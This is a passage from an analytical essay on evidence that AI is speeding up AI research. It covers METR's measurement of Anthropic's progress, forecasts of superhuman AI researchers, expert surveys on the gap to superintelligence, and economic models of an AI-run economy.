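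METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

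The result depends a good deal on the method. Other analyses of the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

Much also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with scores that jumped once, with the larger Mythos model, and otherwise rose at the old pace. Adding unreleased models makes that explanation untenable and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But the LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a one-off jump, unlike a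 steeper slope, does not continue.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of the evidence comes from "well-specified tasks", which have clear answers. This leaves out much of what separates a good researcher from a great one, such as deciding which problem is worth a year of work. The TASTE test suggested that AI is still weak at judging research proposals. A company could double its progress on the tests while improving much more slowly at these skills. METR itself calls the link between test results and broader ability uncertain, and Anthropic's models are getting close to full marks on many of the tests.

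### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Readers cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that rivals could use it to speed up their own work. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

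Anthropic could also have spent money on inputs other than training compute, by hiring faster or running more experiments. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the company's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and more revenue pays for more of both. But steady revenue growth would more easily explain why progress is fast than why its pace changed, so METR's guess remains plausible.

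AI does not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life". So most of the speed-up must come from people who work faster with AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.)

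Suppose that better software and more training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If the pace doubles from two units to four and training compute still supplies one, software has to supply three, or three times its old rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain. She then assumes, as in the calculation above, that labour and experiments matter equally. Under that assumption, research labour must have sped up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Since faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, she settles on about ten times.

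This would be like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. Giving each researcher a team of ten people would achieve less, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff estimate that they work about twelve times faster, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure, but self-reports are weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the company's staff survey was "mostly capturing vibes".

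If Cotra is right, ten times the labour has produced only two or three times the software progress, and the shortage of computing power is already slowing Anthropic a great deal. If staff have sped up by less than tenfold, each unit of labour adds more progress than she assumes, and the compute objection is weaker. The published data are not enough to show which is true.

### What the companies have said

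In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless things changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. If AI now does work that people used to do, he could fairly call it a major factor in the gains without any change in the overall pace. His remark is therefore much weaker evidence of acceleration than a measured change in the index would be.

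Anthropic's statements have moved towards METR's estimate. The company's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI's research work is a plausible cause. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that still fell short of doubling the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and more than twofold considered plausible.

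METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In early November Anthropic wrote in the documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurement, although Anthropic can see the evidence it removed from METR's report.

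### From a twofold speed-up to a forecast of 2027

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts five days after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up caused by AI at 1.7. This is what we get if AI accounts for 80% of a twofold speed-up on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

Counting 80% of the extra speed in the ordinary way would give 1.8. They now had a measured value for the progress multiplier, which they had previously had to guess, and it was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a value this high in November 2026 below 4%.

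They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in extra research speed per point on the ability index | July or December 2027 |
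| Use Davidson's simple feedback model, assuming an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that have a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

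The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because most of them extend trends from the same company over the same year. The earliest date also comes from the most unusual procedure. Lifland and colleagues kept only the few simulated runs that matched a result to which their model had given a very low probability, and those runs tend to have extreme settings. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

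The input is also uncertain. If 80% of the speed-up is again due to AI, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies an AI-caused speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4. METR's figure of 1.4 with all developers' models implies about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026, so if 1.3 is right, the report would hardly have been a surprise. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters are moving in the right direction, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

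### What a speed-up now implies about progress later

METR's result is strong evidence that AI will take over AI research sooner than most people expected. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that whether progress would then keep accelerating is a separate question. He divides the feedback into three links and considers what METR's report implies about each.

The first link is that more capable AI leads to more research labour. Davidson thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to believe, because labour rose a lot while AI ability rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

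The second link runs from more labour to more research effort, and the shortage of chips would matter here. Progress roughly doubled although training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But the result does not test the more moderate view that a fixed supply of chips would cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but was not confident. Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson became only slightly more optimistic about this link.

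The last link, which *r* describes, runs from research effort to more capable AI. If some of the acceleration had causes other than AI, improvements may have been easier to find than expected. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up therefore has reason to be more optimistic about this link, unless Anthropic also greatly increased its hiring or its experiments. Davidson raised his estimate a little. He considers an explosion more likely than before, but thinks "it could still go either way" and is less convinced than the AI Futures Project.

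His caution seems justified, because a doubled pace today is compatible with *r* either above or below 1. If AI makes researchers ten times as fast over two years, progress will speed up during those years whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.5, because labour is growing much faster than it used to. Progress in the two cases diverges only once AI does all the work and further labour has to come from better software. Until then, part of each year's gain comes from handing more tasks to AI, which a company can do only once per task.

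Anthropic's stock of chips is also still growing, whereas *r* in Eth and Davidson's model describes what happens once that growth stops. People also still do the parts of research that AI does poorly. When they no longer do, AI's weakest research skill will limit the work, and METR's tests provide little evidence about the skills that are hardest to check.

A company could produce better evidence by holding its computing power for experiments fixed for some months and measuring whether each equal gain in software took less time than the one before. Nobody has published such an experiment, and a company racing its rivals has little reason to run one. Davidson points out that full automation would make AI progress much faster than it is today, even if the pace never accelerated after that.

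## What surveys and forecasters say

Researchers gave opinions about the gap between human-level and superhuman AI long before anyone could measure how much AI speeds up research. Müller and Bostrom sent a survey to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

The questionnaire defined a high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents assumed that such a machine would exist at some point, and estimated the chance that a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within 2 years and within 30 years of that point. The question therefore covered progress from typical to best human performance as well as progress beyond it. The median estimates were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years.

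We can turn a pair of answers like this into a rough crossing time. If *p*₂ and *p*₃₀ are the two probabilities, and the yearly chance stays constant between year 2 and year 30, the probability reaches 50% after

2 + 28 × ln[(1 − *p*₂)/0.5] / ln[(1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *p*₃₀)] years.

For 10% and 75%, this gives about 15 years. It is only a rough guide, because the two medians may come from different people.

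The answers differed a lot between the four groups in the survey. AI Impacts has since asked AI researchers a similar question four times, and the table includes the first three surveys. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received 738 responses and also lists the medians from 2016. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received 2,778 responses, and 282 randomly selected respondents answered the question about superintelligence.

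| Who answered | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 10% | 75% | 15 |
| People at conferences on general AI | 15% | 90% | 9 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 10% | 60% | 22 |
| Greek AI researchers | 5% | 55% | 26 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 5% | 50% | 30 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% | 30 |
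| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% | 22 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 10% | 60% | 22 |

The 75% in the first row depends heavily on who replied. People from the conferences on general AI made up a fifth of those invited but 42% of those who answered, because 65% of them replied, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek researchers. They had chosen to attend a conference about building general AI, and the people who ran the survey had hosted it. If we instead average the four groups' medians, the figure for 30 years falls to 64%, close to what AI Impacts found later.

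Müller and Bostrom also mention an older poll that came closer to Grace's question about the human range. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 people at a 2009 conference when machines would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds and when they would do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The respondents gave even odds that machines would pass the exam by 2030 and do the research by 2045, a gap of 15 years. If AI's solutions to famous open problems in 2026 count as research of that standard, AI has already reached the research milestone in mathematics, four years before the date they gave for the school exam.

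### What the later surveys asked

AI Impacts changed both ends of the question. The question now starts from AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help, and ends with AI that is "vastly better than humans at all professions", defined as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

Both changes should make the gap look shorter. "Every task" includes manual work, so the gap is measured only from the point when machines outdo plumbers and surgeons. By then, AI may have been far ahead of people at desk work for years. The end point also allows AI to qualify through price alone. If the cost of running an AI fell fourfold a year, as in the example from Genewein and colleagues, it would fall a thousandfold in five years. Anyone who took the wording literally and expected costs to keep falling should have been nearly certain of "superintelligence" within 30 years.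 The median answer was 60%, so many respondents were probably picturing a large increase in ability and ignoring the part about price.

Respondents were more confident of a dramatic speedup in technological progress than of vastly better AI. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance of such a speedup, for example tenfold, within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The difference is odd, because a decade at ten times the pace would bring a century's worth of progress, including in AI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But the mismatch suggests that respondents did not base their estimates on a model of how AI progresses.

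The 2023 answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when it wrote its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports more recent interviews with 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff. It is hard to say whose view deserves more weight, because company staff see unreleased models and know how much AI helps with their own work, but they also have more to gain from believing in rapid progress.

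### Dates of arrival are a separate matter

Most forecasts are about when human-level AI will arrive, and we can infer little from them about how long the step to superintelligence will take. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 could expect superintelligence a month later or fifty years later.

The surveys show that forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are only loosely connected to forecasts of how long the step to superhuman AI will take. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047, according to AI Impacts, but their median answers about the step to superhuman AI did not change. The median probability that this step would take two years or less was 10% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, despite enormous changes in AI. Perhaps researchers saw the new models as evidence only about when human-level AI would arrive. But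 10% is also a natural answer for people who think something is unlikely and can't calculate the probability.

Predictions of when general AI will arrive have shifted even more on forecasting platforms. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for its definitions of general AI went from about fifty years away to about five. They also found that asking about the same definition in different ways can move a survey's date by ten to fifteen years.

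Individual forecasters mix the two questions more often than surveys do. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by AI "timelines", from the first AI with certain abilities to the point at which humans can no longer change the outcome. For example, the three forecasts that drew the most attention in November 2026 are all about arrival dates, and readers have to break them down to learn anything about the gap.

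### Christiano, Patel and Erdil

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave the most dramatic forecast. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He meant AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling.

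No AI yet matches the best experts at everything, so for superintelligence to arrive within a year, AI would have to reach that level and go far beyond it in the same year. Christiano must therefore give at least a one-in-three chance to a gap of less than a year between the two, again assuming no slowdown. His main reason, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), is that companies are automating AI development, which rapidly increases both the amount and the quality of the labour. This is consistent with his older argument that developers find easy improvements as they go, because more labour would find them sooner.

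Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but his view changed within a few months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Patel calls this superintelligence, but by most definitions researchers use, it is human-level AI, measured against the best people, so his forecast roughly stops short of the step to clearly superhuman AI.

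Mathematics changed Patel's mind most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 one took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Patel concedes that AI has been better at proving things than at asking deep new questions, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on this point. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want new concepts that help people understand the subject, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model. Many useful methods also combine existing ideas. A researcher friend of Patel's argues that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, could have appeared two years earlier.

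The comparison is persuasive for well-defined problems in AI research. It is weaker for the rest because AI companies, unlike mathematicians, need scarce chips to test their ideas at full scale.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the feedback loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance of a software intelligence explosion over the next three years, large enough to fit, say, ten years of progress into six months. Erdil's main reason is that the evidence for such a long run of self-improvement isn't strong enough to justify high confidence. Patel summarizes Erdil's view as a roughly 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%, in line with the AI Futures Project's recent update.

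Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is another arrival date, for a broader milestone than automating AI research. Erdil does not estimate the gap if there is no explosion, but it would presumably be much longer, since developers would have to keep buying chips and collecting data to make progress. In Patel's account, the two agreed that 20% and 50% are not very far apart and that either would justify serious preparation. The difference matters little for deciding what to do, but they still disagree about whether the short gap is the normal case or the exception.

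### Wording and who replies

Asking about automating all occupations instead of all tasks moved one survey's forecast from 2047 to 2116, but wording had a far larger effect in another survey. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. When the question asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number, and gave the odds of events such as being struck by lightning for comparison, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

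The questions about the gap called for percentages and offered no comparisons, so a median of 10% for two years might mean little more than "unlikely". They also covered only 2 and 30 years, while most of the calculations based on computing power or research effort give a gap between one year and about fifteen. We have to interpolate to estimate what researchers think about that range.

Who chose to reply seems to have affected the later surveys less than Müller and Bostrom's. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, but it offered them $50 each and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people with strong views about superintelligence had no special reason to answer. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts did find some imbalances, such as a lower response rate among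 people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates. This group expected human-level AI earlier, so having them underrepresented makes the forecasts slightly too late. These checks mostly concern arrival dates and the risk of extinction, but the answers about the gap are unlikely to be much more skewed.

### How well people have forecast AI

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts less so, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed that figure by July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he still predicted only about a third of the FrontierMath score that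 models achieved.

Other forecasts show the same tendency. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. AI did so about a year later. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answers from experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

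People who expected fast progress have made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a survey in which half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. The respondents' median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is a reason to take forecasts of early arrival more seriously, though the company leaders' record is a reason not to simply choose the earliest.

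None of this directly tests forecasts of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. Nobody can score a prediction of "10% within two years" until human-level AI exists, and even then there will be only one case. A forecaster can also be badly wrong about when human-level AI arrives and right about what follows. Suppose somebody expected human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence in 2065, and human-level AI arrives in 2030. If it came early because all AI progress is twice as fast as expected, superintelligence should follow in about ten years instead of twenty. But if it came early because exams, proofs and programming were easier than they looked, the twenty years could still be right.

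The scored forecasts also concern things that are easy to count, such as test scores and revenue, while the last part of the gap may depend on judgement that is hard to check. Even so, AI researchers as a group have repeatedly expected too little from AI, so the 22-year gap they gave in surveys is more likely to be too long than too short, though Todd's results do not show by how much.

Some forecasts can be tested before people agree that superintelligence has arrived. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to accelerate rapidly if AI first achieved certain test results. Once AI achieves those results, we can check whether the acceleration follows.

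## What the gap means for an economy run on AI

The length of the gap would determine the kind of AI that businesses have time to adopt. If the transition is slow, as Grace expected, and takes perhaps twenty years, human-level AI would remake the economy long before clearly superhuman AI exists. Companies would use AI first for simple office work, then for the work of experienced professionals, and finally for the work of the best experts, so different groups of workers would face competition from it at different times.

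If the step from human-level to clearly superhuman AI takes a year, an economy run on human-level AI barely has time to form. A bank might decide in January to reorganize around AI as good as its average accountant. By December it could rent AI better than any accountant, and its new organization would already be out of date. Retraining schemes and laws that governments had designed for AI at the level of ordinary workers would be out of date too.

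In either case, AI is unlikely to match workers in strict order of pay, from lowest to highest. In 2026, models settled famous open problems in mathematics but still could not automate Epoch AI's everyday work, and driverless cars still had trouble with road closures. Some of the best-paid workers may face competition from AI years before some of the worst-paid.

A long gap between human-level and clearly superhuman AI would give people enough time to adapt only if human-level AI itself changed the economy slowly, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would.

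### An economy of copied people

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer simulation of one person's brain, so it starts out as clever as that person. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects all ems to be copied from a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, most of them among the most productive alive. Ems would therefore be human-level AI by the standard of top professionals, and Hanson's argument does not depend on any of them being cleverer than every human.

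An economy of ems, or emulated human brains, would differ from ours because companies could copy workers. A company that needed forty engineers for an afternoon could copy a good team, run it much faster than humans think, and delete the copies in the evening. Hanson thinks most ems would be short-lived copies. They would work most of the time, for wages close to the cost of keeping them running.

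Hanson explained the low wages in Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*. Once manufacturers can make em computers quickly, competition pushes the wage for each type of job down to

rent for the hardware + (cost of training / number of trained copies) + a premium,

where the premium is whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training an em as a tax lawyer costs $1 million and the owner makes a million copies, each copy has to earn back only one dollar of that cost. A person who wants the same job has to accept the same pay, which would be far less than a human needs to live on.

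The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and Hanson's baseline is that a brain-emulation economy would double at least once a month. Two years at that pace is 24 doublings, which would make the economy nearly 17 million times as large. Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) gives a historical argument for such a jump. When humanity moved from foraging to farming, and again from farming to industry, growth became more than a hundred times faster before the economy had doubled once at the old rate. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to less than two months.

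Two earlier transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and developers have built language models instead of scanning brains. But the argument about wages requires only software that does a job as well as a good professional and costs little to copy, so it applies equally to language models and ems.

### How cheap human-level work could become

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman asks what would happen if AI could do the work of top professionals on 20 watts, the power that a human brain uses. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, thousands of times as much as humanity uses now. Harvesting 5% to 10% of it would supply each person with about a million watts, enough to run

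1,000,000 / 20 = 50,000

AIs that each do the work of one brain. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. An AI that did such work for all 8,760 hours of the year would produce $876,000 worth, so 50,000 of them would produce about $44 billion worth for every person on Earth. (Shulman rounds this up to more than $50 billion.)

The calculation uses today's prices, which would collapse long before everybody had 50,000 professionals working for them, so it measures an amount of work, not an income. Present chips also use far more than 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, which Shulman compares with a brain, draws about 700 watts. A million watts per person would still run an enormous workforce of about 1,400 AIs each on H100s.

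The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that greater intelligence might bring steeply declining returns. Shulman agreed that this happens in weather forecasting, where exponentially more computing power extends the forecast by only a few days. But he said his argument mostly requires AI to reach the upper end of human ability. When a country's population doubles, its output can double too once businesses have built the factories and offices they need. Shulman expects adding AI workers to have the same effect, even if none is smarter than the best people.

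Wiblin also asked why computers have not already sped up economic growth. Shulman answered that they have been able to do only a small share of the economy's tasks. Arithmetic became billions of times cheaper, but businesses had limited use for more of it when everything else stayed the same. Historically, each doubling of computing power has brought the computer industry only about a fifth of a doubling in revenue. Shulman expects this to rise to a full doubling or more as AI becomes able to replace whole workers, so we could check his argument against the industry's revenue well before AI matches people at everything.

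Work that AI can already do is also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues assume that computing costs fall fourfold each year, through cheaper hardware and algorithms that make running a finished model about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the $1 billion job in their example would cost about $250,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and a little under $1,000 after ten. The prices that customers pay have fallen even faster, by a factor of about 5 to 13 a year in the studies Genewein and colleagues cite.

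Genewein and colleagues call the result "cognitive industrialization". Work that only the largest AI companies can now afford would become a commodity, like the products of mechanized factories. They imagine that almost anyone could spend a few dollars to repeat the kind of run that recently translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

This would happen even if the best models stopped improving today, so it does not depend on how long the gap is or whether AI ever crosses it. But the price of useful work might fall more slowly if newer models need much more computing power or companies keep their chips for research. In computer security, attackers and defenders might both use far more AI as it gets cheaper.

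### More researchers without cleverer ones

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse apply similar reasoning to research. They start from parity, the point at which AI contributes as much to the world's research as all human researchers do. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If recent trends continue past parity, AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year, because each year the computing power available for running AI grows 2.5-fold and running a model of a given ability becomes ten times as efficient. AI research effort grows fivefold a year in their conservative scenario, in which developers can no longer increase the size of training runs and AI does not set off a feedback loop of software improvement.

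Neither figure requires an AI smarter than a human expert, because both measure growth in the number of AI researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that using some of the gains to make the AIs smarter would raise the total even faster.

If the world started with 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts and their number grew 25-fold each year, they would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers after 1.4 years. With fivefold annual growth, this would take 2.9 years. If the step from expert-level to clearly superhuman AI takes longer than that, AI no better than human experts would do most of the world's research for a time.

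More researchers do not produce proportionally more discoveries, because they duplicate each other's work and the easy ideas run out. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with the formula

growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^0.75 / *A*^2.4,

where *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. To make technology advance ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To maintain that pace for a decade as ideas get harder to find, it then has to grow 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29. A century of progress in ten years would therefore take about 620 times today's research effort. Effort in the conservative scenario grows ten-million-fold over the decade, which by the same formula would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress.

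But the formula treats research as pure thought. Many experiments have to happen one after another, and drug trials on people take time no matter how many researchers there are. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace the power of *S* with a logarithm, so that extra researchers soon add almost nothing, and they credit the point to Phil Trammell. The same ten-million-fold increase then makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that on this version the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

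They still expect it, partly because AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing and designing the best experiments. It could also reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. These replies are reasonable for materials science or computational biology, where simulations already work fairly well, but weaker where nobody understands a process well enough to simulate it.

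### Tasks that AI cannot do

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones describes research as a set of tasks, some for machines and some for people, in which slow tasks hold back the rest. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If a project has two equally important inputs and one improves without limit, output also rises without limit at an elasticity of 1, but only doubles at 0.5.

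Jones mostly uses 0.5, which is the estimate for the median field in a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. For illustration, he assumes that machines of all kinds, from computers to microscopes, now perform half of all research tasks and account for a third of research spending. His formula for how many times faster research would progress per dollar then simplifies to

[(2 − *ρ*) / (3√*λ*) + 2*ρ*/3]^−2,

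where *ρ* is the share of today's human tasks that people still do and *λ* is how many times more productive machines become. The table shows the results for several values.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as now | Machines ten times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
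| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | No limit |

Infinitely productive machines would only slightly more than double the pace of research if people kept all their present tasks. Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. At this elasticity, AI cannot do that until it takes over about half of the tasks people do now.

Under this formula, the gap between human-level and superhuman AI may also matter less than it seems. In Jones's model, only the ratio of a machine's productivity to its price affects the result, so making AI ten times cheaper does as much for research as making it ten times better. If costs fall fourfold a year, AI that gets no cleverer would do 64 times as much work per dollar after three years. Superhuman ability would add something that lower costs don't mainly by letting AI take over tasks that expert-level AI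 could not do, for example by inventing robots that can run a laboratory.

Jones supports the low elasticity with an example from economics. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take a lifetime by hand, but a computer does it in a minute. Yet our understanding of economics has not improved nearly as fast, because other tasks hold it back.

Jones adds that slow tasks limit progress within each field, and slow fields then limit growth in the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse dispute the second limit. They argue that the overall pace of technology is an average, so rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for little progress in medicine. This seems right if we are counting discoveries, but Jones's view is more convincing for living standards, because new theorems don't meet people's need for a house or a hip replacement.

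The estimate of 0.5 is less certain than the table suggests. It comes from a study of how research output varies with the people who contribute, not with the abilities of machines. An elasticity that fits the differences between researchers may also fail when one input grows a millionfold, because laboratories would then have strong reason to reorganize their work around that input.

### A worked example for the whole economy

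The following example is our own. Suppose that output depends equally on cognitive and physical work. Cognitive work grows 25-fold, as AI research effort does in one year of MacAskill and Moorhouse's faster scenario, while physical work stays fixed. At an elasticity of 1, output rises by a factor of

√(25 × 1) = 5.

At an elasticity of 0.5, it rises by a factor of only

1 / (0.5/25 + 0.5/1) ≈ 1.9.

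| Growth in cognitive work | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 0.5 if physical work doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 25-fold | 5-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 625-fold | 25-fold | 2.0-fold | 4.0-fold |

At the lower elasticity, a second year of 25-fold growth in cognitive work would add only 4% to output. This limit would be the same whether the extra work came from more AIs or cleverer ones. Doubling physical work, by contrast, would nearly double output.

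If pay reflects what each kind of work adds to output, cognitive work's share of income would fall from 50% to about 4% after the first 25-fold increase, and pay for an hour of physical work would rise 3.7-fold. Accountants would then lose most of their income, while builders and nurses would become much richer. In Hanson's economy, by contrast, competition drives wages towards the cost of hardware.

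But high pay for physical work also gives companies a strong incentive to build robots. Shulman expects AI to quickly solve the problem of controlling them, after which companies would build billions. The supply of physical labor would then no longer be fixed, and wages for it would eventually come under the same pressure as wages for office work. How long the builders and nurses stayed rich would depend mostly on how fast factories could produce robots. A superhuman AI might design better robots and factories, so the gap could make this stage of economic change much shorter or longer.

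### Slow adoption

Businesses may also be slow to use AI for work it can already do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". As Genewein and colleagues summarize this view, human-level AI could have profound effects, but they would be no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and slow enough for societies to adapt without great disruption.

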